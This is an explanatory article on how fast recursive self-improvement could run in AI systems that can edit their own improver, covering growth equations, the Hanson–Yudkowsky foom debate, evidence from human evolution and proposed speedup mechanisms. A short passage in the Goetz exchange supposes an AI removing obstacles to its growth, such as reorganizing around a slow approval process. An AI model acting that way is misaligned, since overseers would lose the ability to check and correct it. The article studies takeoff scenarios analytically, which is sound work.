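# The speed of recursive self-improvement in AI systems without a protected meta level

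## What a protected meta level is, and what it means to remove it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement that makes the improver better at producing further improvements. The term is used mostly in the study of artificial intelligence, for programs that rewrite their own code and, more loosely, for models that help engineers train the next model. People have argued since the 1960s about how fast it would run. Some expect a sudden rise to abilities far beyond those of humans. Others expect growth to continue roughly in line with historical trends, or to speed up for a while and then run into limits. They disagree because in nearly every process of improvement known so far, the part that does the improving stays much the same while its products change, whereas an AI system might be able to change that part as well.

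The vocabulary comes from *Optimization and the Singularity*, a June 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The site Read the Sequences now carries it as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as optimization processes, which find rare good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. For example, putting car parts together at random would almost never produce something that travels, but engineers routinely build cars that do. The object level is what the process works on. The meta level is the part that does the optimizing, and it determines how the process finds improvements and which ones it keeps. A protected meta level is one that the process cannot change while it runs.

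### Three processes with a fixed improver

Before humans, the object level of natural selection consisted of organisms such as dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and its meta level consisted of mutation, recombination and the unequal survival of offspring. A cat is far more complicated than the procedure that produced it. Evolution builds on its own results, since each new adaptation opens the way to others, but this happens among the organisms, and no change in a cat's genes rewrites natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore calls selection a "protected interpreter", borrowing a programmer's phrase for a program that runs other programs and can't be overwritten by them.

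Human science also has a protected meta level, the human brain. Theories and instruments are the object level, and each discovery makes more discoveries possible. But scientists' brains have the same cortex and cerebellum as the brains of the first farmers. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, classes human progress as self-improvement that is not recursive, because people inherit more knowledge than their ancestors did but learn it with the same brain.

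The third case is a hypothetical program that holds some code for scheduling deliveries. Every night it makes a hundred small random changes to that code, runs each variant on the same test problems and keeps the fastest. After a year the scheduling code may look nothing like the original, but the loop that varies, tests and selects it has not changed. In a July 2006 exchange on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for discussing advanced AI, one contributor described a top layer of this kind as "a chunk of fixed code". It works like an auctioneer who takes the highest bid without knowing what lies behind it.

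Progress can be fast, and can accelerate, even with a protected meta level. In Yudkowsky's account, optimizers throughout the history of life and technology have worked at a constant rate but turned out products at an accelerating one, because good designs tend to lie close to better designs. He compares this to a jumper whose legs never change but who finds a better island with each leap.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

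The idea that a machine might improve the improver goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, finds the same mechanism in a 1959 text by Good. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it concerned when the process might start, so its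 failure is little evidence about how fast the process would go.

Good shows that the first machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the design would take, so his argument leaves the speed of improvement open. If the first machine's successor is ten points more capable, the next only five points more capable than that, and the next two and a half, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than twenty points in all. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise that would rule this out, which is that within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much further improvement a given gain in ability yields, and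 sketched three outcomes. Poor returns lead to an "intelligence fizzle", roughly break-even returns to an "intelligence combustion" in which the economy grows faster but gradually, and large returns to the explosion that Good had in mind.

Writers use RSI in wider and narrower senses. LessWrong gives a narrow definition, in which a system must improve its own ability to improve itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term "very inclusively", counting cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, an AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing its own files, or the gains soon peter out. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes RSI on his blog as AI systems helping to train their successors. In the wide sense, RSI can happen with most of the meta level still protected, for instance when a model writes training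 code while engineers choose the experiments and a standard algorithm adjusts the weights. We can therefore infer little about speed from the fact that a laboratory practises RSI unless we also know which parts of the improver its gains reach.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed depends on how long that transition takes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include speed in their definition of an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. LessWrong defines a "hard takeoff" as fast, abrupt and local, where "local" means that one system or project pulls away from the rest. A takeoff can be fast without being local, for example if AI advanced very quickly across a hundred competing firms at once.

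### Protection comes in degrees

Even evolution has, a few times, produced things that changed how evolution works. Yudkowsky's examples are sexual recombination, cells and DNA, and he notes that biologists divide the history of life around such events. Writing and the scientific method also changed how people think, but less deeply, because they gave people new ways to use their brains without changing how the brain is built. For example, Yudkowsky remarks that inventing Bayes's theorem did not make its first inventor someone who reasons by it.

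Earlier programs fall along the same scale. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), starts with learning programs of the 1950s such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which improved with practice but never changed its learning algorithm. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, went further by storing its own rules of thumb in a form it could rewrite. But Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The program could change its rules, but a person outside it judged them. At the far end of the scale is Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. It can change every component this way, including the part that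 proposes changes and the theorem prover that checks them.

Today's AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it. Ren and colleagues call this software the scaffold and divide it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Designers can choose separately whether the model and each part of the scaffold stay fixed or can change.

| Part | What it does | Does it optimize? |
|---|---|---|
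| Task code | Solves the tasks | No; it is the object level |
| Improvement procedure | Proposes changes | Yes |
| Model weights | Supply the reasoning behind both the task work and the proposed changes | Yes, when the model proposes changes |
| Evaluator | Measures how good each change is | Yes; it sets what counts as better |
| Selection rule | Determines which changes stay | Yes |
| Hardware | Executes the instructions | No |

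Most of these parts have been fixed in some systems and editable in others, so the term "self-improving" is a poor guide to how much of its meta level a system can edit. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement broadly enough to include updates made by an outside training algorithm, as long as the agent's own activity generated the data. They also distinguish object-level skills, such as a stored routine for collecting wood in a game, from meta-level skills, such as a routine for writing new tools or revising the agent's own prompts. The improver itself changes only when the agent improves its meta-level skills too.

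A frozen model, whose weights stay unchanged while the code around it is rewritten, is the case most likely to mislead. The agent may edit everything in its scaffold, including its instructions for editing, but the same weights still produce the ideas for the edits. The agent is much like a scientist who keeps improving her methods with a brain she cannot alter. Researchers have built a number of self-editing agents this way, and their results provide some evidence about an open improvement procedure but much less about an open meta level.

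A system has no protected meta level if none of its optimizing is done by a fixed part, though other parts can stay fixed. Yudkowsky concedes that machine code, and beneath it the laws of physics, would remain "a protected level of a sort" for any program. But a processor executes a good search algorithm and a useless one equally faithfully, so it has no influence on which designs the search finds. The human brain, by contrast, does a great deal of optimizing itself and makes its own mistakes, regardless of what a person has been taught.

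This test shows where optimization happens, which is a separate question from what limits speed. Fixed hardware does no optimizing, but it can still be the bottleneck, because even a much better training method can't run until chips are available. Conversely, the rule "keep whatever scores highest" takes almost no time to run, but it belongs to the meta level, so a system that cannot change it still has a protected part.

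### The growth equation

Most attempts to put the question of speed into mathematics start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast that capability is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The argument depends on the exponent r, which measures the returns, or how much faster the system improves as it becomes more capable. The table shows a system that starts at A = 1, with k = 0.1 per month.

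| r | Effect of doubling A on the speed of improvement | Growth of A | A after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Linear | 2.2 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as fast | Quadratic | 2.6 |
| 1 | Twice as fast | Exponential | 3.3 |
| 2 | Four times as fast | Infinite at a finite date | No value: infinite at month 10 |

When r = 0, the system's ability, A, has no effect on its rate of progress. At r = 1/2, greater ability speeds up progress, but the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. At r = 1, the percentage growth rate is constant. Above 1, it keeps rising, and A passes every finite level before a fixed date. With r = 2, for example, the first doubling takes five months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten months. If r is barely above 1, A still becomes infinite, but much later. With r = 1.1, A is about 3.6 after a year, only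 slightly ahead of the exponential case (r = 1), and doesn't become infinite until month 100.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to reach that infinity. The usual view is that the equation stops describing the process some time before then. It can still be useful up to that point, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that will later run out of room.

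It is also far from clear what A measures. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Robin Hanson, in *Stuck In Throat* (2008), doubted that a single "smarts" parameter could summarize most of what different AIs can do. Even where people agree on what to measure, the scale matters. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The same history therefore gives r = 0 on one scale and r = 1 on the other. Some scales can even reach infinity. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes on some kind of task, it becomes infinite once the system stops making them, which would be remarkable but is possible. So a claim that AI progress is "exponential" means little without a stated scale. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date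 depends less on the scale, and Ord shows that switching from a measure to its logarithm doesn't change the answer.

### Three searchers over twelve months

Removing protection lets a program rewrite its own search procedure, but it does not determine whether the program's rate of improvement will rise or fall. Suppose three programs each search for improvements to a product once a month, and each begins by making its product 10% better. The first has a fixed search procedure and continues to find a 10% improvement every month. The second can rewrite its search procedure, and its monthly rate grows by a tenth each time, to 11%, then 12.1%. The third can also rewrite its search procedure, but its rate shrinks by a tenth each month, to 9%, then 8.1%.

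| Searcher | Rate in month 12 | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10% a month | 10% | 1.8x | 3.1x | 9.8x |
| Editable, rate rising | 29% | 2.1x | 7.1x | about 1,340x |
| Editable, rate falling | 3.1% | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.4x |

After half a year, an observer with a noisy measure of quality might not be able to tell the three searchers apart, but after two years their quality differs widely. The third never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting quality.

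The second searcher's growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation above doesn't separate these two kinds of growth, because any exponent above 1 gives both. Ord separates them with a similar case, in which monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, which is very fast but finite at every date. What he calls singular growth, where A passes every finite level before a fixed date, would also require the generation time, the time for one full cycle of improvement, to shrink towards zero.

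A searcher that can improve itself may still slow down, because its remaining problems may get harder faster than it gets better. Suppose that growing difficulty alone would cut the rate of improvement by a fifth each month, and that each month's self-editing makes the searcher an eighth more effective. Each month's rate is then nine tenths of the previous month's, as with the third searcher. After a year, this searcher would reach 2.0 times its starting point, while a fixed searcher with the same increasingly hard problem would reach only about 1.6 times. Progress slows even though the editing helps every month. The speed therefore depends on how much each rewrite adds to the searcher's ability and how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find, as well as on whether the meta level is editable.

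## The case for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to redesign itself completely, including its own search procedure, would either speed up or slow down to an extreme, and that a capable enough one would speed up. He made the argument in a June 2008 essay, available on Read the Sequences, and developed it at the end of that year in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from both sides. "Foom" is slang for the outcome Yudkowsky predicted, in which one AI far surpasses everything around it within weeks or hours.

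### The argument in steps

1. Optimizers on Earth have so far had protected meta levels, so they have worked at a roughly constant rate.
2. Their products still improved at an accelerating rate, because discoveries led to further discoveries. The rare changes that did reach the optimizer, such as sex and science, each began a new and faster epoch.
3. Within an epoch, a graph of progress against time is therefore also a graph of progress against effort, since a constant optimizer puts in the same effort every year.
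4. An AI that understands and can redesign all of itself feeds its product back into the optimizer. The effort it puts in each year then changes as it improves, and the two graphs come apart.
5. Anyone who extends the historical graph of progress against time is "drawing the wrong graph". The one to extend is product against effort. Even if that curve keeps its old shape, progress over time will look nothing like the past.

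None of this guarantees a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky expects a weak AI to achieve nothing by modifying itself, much as a chimpanzee would achieve nothing if told to rewrite its own brain. He also says the reasoning is by analogy and supports qualitative predictions at best. The argument depends on how product grows with effort, and on whether that relationship stays the same when an AI supplies the effort instead of evolution or people.

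### The five layers

In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky divides the work behind any solved problem into five layers, though he admits that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

| Layer | In humans | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Its programmers, and later perhaps the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The brain's circuits, such as those for vision and memory | The algorithms that do the same kind of work |
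| Metaknowledge | Methods of discovery, such as science and mathematics | Methods of discovery |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What it knows about the problem |
| Object level | Designing a bridge | Writing a chess program |

In human history, advances in the lower three layers have contributed a great deal to one another. Better farming fed more people who could specialize in invention, and better methods of discovery produced more knowledge. But no advance in these layers has changed the brain's circuits.

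Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an AI that is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and use its better memory on every later problem, including the next rewrite. The AI would then be improving its own top layer through what looks like an ordinary programming task, such as writing a chess program.

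Hal Finney, one of the post's readers, asked how the AI would know that the new algorithm was better. For example, the algorithm might store memories faster but retrieve them more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would understand what each part of itself contributed to the rest. He conceded that an AI without this understanding would have more difficulty rewriting itself, and that human programmers would then do most of the work of improving it.

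Other readers said that humanity was already improving itself recursively. Yudkowsky answered that they were overlooking the cognitive layer, because people can't observe their own brain circuits at work and can see how much those circuits matter only through comparisons. Chimpanzees, whose circuits differ from ours, do no science. Early AI programs had large stores of human facts but nothing like the brain's algorithms, and in his view they showed no intelligence. These comparisons are good reasons to think that a better cognitive layer would be worth a lot, but they are not evidence that an AI could easily build one.

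### Letting the product supply the effort

Yudkowsky introduces the mathematics with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who instead uses the interest to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Reinvesting changes the equation from y = mt to dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential.

His general rule replaces y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). The letter y means different things in the two equations. Here, let y be the total effort so far, measured in years of work by the original, fixed optimizer. Let F(y) be the product of that effort, scaled so that a product of 1 means the AI works as fast as the original optimizer did. Without feedback, y grows by one each year. With feedback, the product determines how fast the work is done, so y grows at a rate of F(y) per year.

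In the comments on another post, Yudkowsky gave the examples of y = t^2 becoming dy/dt = y^2 and y = log t becoming dy/dt = log y. The table gives the results for both and for two cases in between, all starting with a product of 1.

| Product F(y) | Fixed optimizer, year 10 | Fixed optimizer, year 100 | With feedback, year 10 | With feedback, year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y^2 | 121 | 10,201 | Infinite at year 1 | Infinite at year 1 |
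| y | 11 | 101 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| square root of y | 3.3 | 10 | 6 | 51 |
| log y | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

In the y^2 case, effort is y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after half a year and 10 after nine tenths of a year, when the product is 100, and becomes infinite at the end of the year. In the log y case, feedback makes little difference. The AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and after a century it is only about a third ahead of the fixed optimizer.

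The table shows that when returns are less than proportional, an AI that starts out as capable as the fixed optimizer pulls ahead as soon as it improves at all. This contradicts Yudkowsky's remark that the recursive version will be slower than the original in that case. He would be right about an AI that starts out weaker. For instance, an AI that starts at y = 1 does no work and never improves, because log y is 0.

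*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a case in which the historical curve is exponential. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers work at a constant pace. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, Yudkowsky calculates, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it nine, the one after that four and a half, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He thinks this is a good reason to expect faster progress than the old trend, though he doesn't offer it as a forecast, since physical limits would intervene. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent any speedup, he argues, human engineers could not have sustained exponential progress either.

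Inferring the curve from history in this way has two problems. First, engineering effort was not constant, since Intel's research spending also grew exponentially, as Yudkowsky points out. This doesn't weaken his case much, because computing power grew faster than spending, so the returns were still more than proportional. Second, the historical curve may already include some of the feedback. In December 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would barely speed up progress, perhaps shortening the doubling time from 18 months to 17. A former Intel employee replied that chip designers relied heavily on simulation, and that design cycles would shrink nearly in proportion to the computing power available. Yudkowsky said he had not known this. If faster chips were already speeding up chip design, adding feedback to the historical curve counts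 some of it twice.

### Does a recursive system either flatline or blow up?

Yudkowsky claims that a process with many layers whose output feeds back into its top layer "should either flatline or blow up". A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a possibility he calls an extremely narrow "keyhole".

Yudkowsky gives two programs as examples of flatlining. An optimizing compiler, which translates source code into efficient machine code, can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster. Processing itself again gains nothing, because it still applies the same optimizations. EURISKO changed its own rules for a few rounds before it also stopped improving. Yudkowsky expects a new AI to stall in the same way if left alone, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements became large enough to lead to more.

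The claim that growth must either flatline or explode is false as a general statement. If the product is the square root of accumulated effort, it rises by half a unit every year forever. More generally, in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is accumulated effort, growth is polynomial for any r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.9, for example, effort grows with the tenth power of time. Only steady exponential growth requires an exact value, r = 1.

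Yudkowsky's 2013 example of a nuclear reactor helps to explain why the gap might seem narrower than it is. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had to keep the reactor within a very narrow range because the multiplication factor stayed the same however many neutrons there were. In an AI whose remaining problems get harder as it improves, the corresponding factor would drift down towards 1 and stay near it without anyone controlling it.

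Yudkowsky could defend a weaker claim about pace. He doubts that the rate of progress would be "in any sense anthropomorphic", meaning on a scale that people could follow. Polynomial growth with a large enough k could overtake all of human science in an afternoon, and with a small enough k it would look like stagnation. So a gradual takeoff needs a suitable k as well as a suitable exponent. But feedback alone does not determine k, which also depends on things such as how fast the hardware runs and how long each experiment takes.

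He also has an argument from history, which is that constant brains have already produced exponential progress. The simplest model of this has two layers. Let K be knowledge and c the ability of the brains that produce it, with both starting at 1:

dK/dt = cK

While c stays at 1, knowledge grows exponentially. Now let knowledge improve the brains as well:

dc/dt = K

Both quantities then become infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57, where one unit of time is how long knowledge took to grow 2.7-fold with fixed brains. So if progress is exponential with a protected meta level, and opening that level brings proportional gains, the result is an explosion. But this result depends on the choice of the second equation. If ability can never exceed three times the human level, knowledge ends up growing exponentially at three times the old rate and never becomes infinite in finite time. History provides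 almost no evidence about the second equation, because human brains stayed the same throughout.

Even the first equation is uncertain. In a postscript, Yudkowsky withdrew his description of human knowledge as growing exponentially. He was confident about the output of goods, which grows partly because people reinvest in machines, but no longer sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before. He also wrote that his conclusion might fail if the curves all change just beyond the range anyone has observed, or if intelligent design of minds has diminishing returns where blind evolution had accelerating ones, though he considered both unlikely.

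### The exchange with Phil Goetz

Phil Goetz, commenting on the post, called "flatline or blow up" its most important and controversial claim and asked for better support. He wrote that the intuition is convincing only if the whole process contains no negative feedback, which he thought unlikely. He also thought that knowledge keeps building on itself only when people apply it to new fields. People who stay in one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep progress constant. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would therefore get only logarithmic returns.

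Yudkowsky asked Goetz to name a plausible negative feedback other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky did see negative feedback in human economies, where bureaucracies expand during good times and get in the way of growth. But he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which he thought an AI wouldn't share. He also asked why an AI that did meet such a mechanism wouldn't remove it.

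That answer is reasonable for some obstacles. An AI could reorganize its work around a slow approval process, whereas a uranium brick can't push out the rod that absorbs its neutrons. But reorganizing won't make a hard mathematical problem easy. The answer also leaves out the simplest route to gradual growth, the square-root case, which requires only diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on his historical case against diminishing returns.

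Goetz still argued that diminishing returns were powerful and that nobody could judge their strength by intuition. He was willing to call a sudden takeoff probable, but if Yudkowsky thought it almost inevitable, he wanted equations with specific numbers. He added that societies take on more complexity as they become more capable, until their problems again slightly exceed their abilities, and that an AI might do the same.

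Yudkowsky had no such numbers in 2008, and he said in the post that he did not think equations of this kind could describe a self-improving AI. By 2013 he was asking for something close to what Goetz wanted. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes that each side write down its curve of returns so that others can check it against history. Yudkowsky also warns against picking a favourite curve from the past. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen only linearly with exponential increases in computing power, while world output has grown exponentially. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases.

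### The evidence from human evolution

Natural selection is the only known process that has built better and better general-purpose brains, so it offers the most direct evidence about returns at the cognitive layer. Yudkowsky treats it as an optimizer of roughly constant strength that works without understanding. If each step towards intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer, but his 2013 report puts the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years and the interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at about 1.8 million. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, so human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times bigger than a chimpanzee's.

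These species are only convenient labels on the fossil record, and the mental distance between them is hard to measure. Yudkowsky answers that brain size over time looks linear or slightly faster than linear. He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have caught up while our ancestors struggled with the harder steps. None of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the rest, but a single species dominates in thinking.

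A stronger objection is that selection may not have been constant. Once our ancestors competed mainly with their brains, selection for intelligence would have intensified, producing much more optimization in the same number of years. Yudkowsky agrees that this almost certainly happened, but replies with a result from population genetics. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and about 768 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages would usually disappear, and the rest would spread extremely slowly. So if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

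This sets a minimum on each mutation's value for reproduction, which Yudkowsky recognizes is not quite the same as its value for thinking. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one, but an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus. Goetz worried that conditions may have favoured intelligence only briefly and by luck, and that we notice the rapid rise because we are its result. Another reader replied that luck of this kind should be spread over the whole history of life instead of bunched at the end.

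Yudkowsky's argument from evolution to AI depends on the claim that engineers face an easier problem than natural selection did. Evolution can only reach designs whose every intermediate stage is useful, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky therefore expects that engineers will find better minds no harder to design than evolution did, although evolution started much earlier.

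The evidence makes a steep wall between apes and humans unlikely, but it is weaker support for an explosion. Yudkowsky allows that returns may have been strictly linear, and that brains may have appeared to accelerate only because selection grew stronger. Linear returns with feedback give exponential growth, as in the second row of the table above, and exponential growth never becomes infinite in finite time. To get an explosion from linear returns, he needs the additional layer of knowledge that compounds by itself, as in the two-equation model. The fossil record also ends with us, so we can't learn from it whether returns stay the same above the human level.

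### What its defenders have said since deep learning

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky's best guess was a "seed AI", a small, clean program whose builders understood intelligence well enough to let it take over its own improvement. The field instead turned to deep learning, in which engineers write a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of weights. Nobody designs these weights individually or fully understands them.

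Yudkowsky saw early results of this approach as support for his side. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and was superhuman after three days. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that rapid gains evidently did not need self-improvement, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

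AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can quickly overtake centuries of accumulated human skill in one field. But people designed its training algorithm, and the program could not change it. Its meta level was therefore protected, so its fast progress is no evidence of what would happen without that protection. Go also has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. Yudkowsky granted that Go was a closed system and that the program was nothing like a general AI.

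A more significant change came in June 2022 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger maintain that deep learning has not seriously undermined the argument, and that a smart enough AI will still improve rapidly and leave humans far behind. But they now think people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic abilities before it has done much self-improvement, because its own mind may be too complicated for it to untangle. They still give self-improvement a decent chance of being important early on.

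This concession separates two claims that had gone together in 2008. If human engineers can produce an AI far beyond human level by ordinary training, the takeoff might be sudden even while the improver is still protected, and the missing meta level would not be the cause. Soares and Bensinger say that they and their colleagues used recursive self-improvement as a deliberately cautious argument against people who thought AI could never far surpass humans. A reader who reviewed the post disputed this history. Around 2006 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, planned to build a seed AI itself, so recursion was also part of its forecast. On that reading, deep learning did count against the forecast, because the most capable systems were developed differently.

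Yudkowsky has since specified that his strong prediction applies to an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he is confident could set off a rapid takeoff. He is less sure the further an AI is below that level, but he stresses that his uncertainty is not evidence that a weaker AI couldn't do it.

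## The mechanisms proposed for the speedup

In posts from late 2008, Yudkowsky listed several ways besides self-editing that an AI's progress might jump, and later writers added more. Most of them would work even in a system that cannot modify its own meta level, so an argument for a fast takeoff that relies only on those does not depend on self-editing.

### Cascades

A cascade is a series of different improvements, each of which makes the next possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guesses that human intelligence arose this way. Modelling other members of the group may have led our ancestors to model themselves, which supported language. Language would then have made politics possible, and politics would have rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. His other example is farming, which supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, though he doubts that they did a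 hundred times as much useful thinking. Farming also led to writing, because settled farmers traded repeatedly and needed records of debts, which developed into writing. Food surpluses also allowed some people to spend their lives on a single subject.

A cascade can look like a sudden break from a distance, even when the optimizer works at a constant rate. It stops when the next valuable change is out of reach. Yudkowsky argues that the cascade that led to humans never started in the chimpanzee's line. He concedes that cascades are very hard to predict and that the transition from ape to human is a sample of one. Cascades are a reason to expect uneven AI progress, but they don't show at what level of ability the jumps will come.

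### Cycles and the nuclear pile

A cycle repeats the same step, using each round's output as the next round's input. Yudkowsky's example is again Fermi's first reactor, a pile of 45,000 graphite blocks with uranium, which stood under the stands of a university sports ground, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team drew out the last control rod in steps. The radiation rose and levelled off after each of the early steps, but kept rising after the final one.

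The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each one leads to f others on average, a single improvement made from outside results in a total of 1 + f + f² + ... improvements, which equals 1/(1 − f) as long as f is below 1.

| Multiplication factor f | Total improvements from one |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,670 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The top row fits a variant of Yudkowsky's self-optimizing compiler, which makes programs 20% faster and searches for optimizations until its time runs out. Once it has optimized itself, it can search further in the same time. The next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%, but no version is more than 25% faster.

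Yudkowsky stresses how different a factor of 0.9994 per round is from one of 1.0006. The difference takes many rounds to show, so how soon anyone notices it depends on how long a round takes. After a hundred rounds, a reaction with the lower factor has shrunk by 6% and one with the higher factor has grown by 6%. After ten thousand, the first has almost died out and the second is about 400 times its original size.

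Fermi could calculate the threshold for his pile because every fission is much like the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges that software improvements differ from one another, since nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggests viewing an AI abstractly enough to estimate its average multiplication factor, but gives no estimate. Fermi's pile shows that a small change can carry a process across a threshold, but it doesn't show where the threshold for AI lies or whether AI research will reach it.

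Only gains that feed back into the loop count towards the factor. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, hoped to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky argues that this never led to runaway improvement because a mouse might make its user 10% more productive, but most of the work of improving computers stayed as hard as before. Hanson asked whether office workers with modern computers were really only 10% more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant. A clerk who handles three times as many invoices does not speed up the design of the next computer.

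### Insight

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything they meet, and general addition would give them no further advantage. Someone who understands addition can handle all of these cases with that one piece of knowledge.

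Chess gives some idea of the savings in computing. Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) reports that a program that searches the tree of possible moves must examine about three times as many positions for each further move it looks ahead, so looking ten moves further would take about 59,000 times as much computing. Human players, by contrast, seem to gain rating points roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes this to people searching the regularities of chess, while a program like Deep Blue searched the raw moves.

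Repeating an insight does not produce further gains. If Newton had gone through the reasoning that led him to calculus again, he would not have produced a calculus twice as powerful. Some problems may also have no shortcuts, and a reader asked Yudkowsky what evidence he had that building intelligence wasn't one of them. Yudkowsky expects the biggest jump when an AI can do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. Another reader pointed out that if nothing dramatic happens before then, people might have years or decades of warning.

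### Recursion proper

In recursion proper, the products of the process change the improver, which need not happen with cascades, cycles or insights. In the nuclear pile, the equivalent would be neutrons rearranging the uranium so that the multiplication factor changed from one round to the next.

Suppose the first batch contains 100 improvements and each later batch is the size of the previous one multiplied by a factor that starts at 0.9. The batches shrink towards zero if the factor stays fixed, but if self-editing raises it by 2% each round, they shrink at first and then grow without limit.

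| Round | Batch with the factor fixed at 0.9 | Batch with the factor rising 2% a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 53 | 72 |
| 12 | 28 | 104 |
| 20 | 12 | about 520 |
| 30 | 4 | about 23,000 |

For the first six rounds, both programs seem to be slowing to a stop. But the example assumes that small batches raise the factor as much as large ones and that a 2% gain can always be found.

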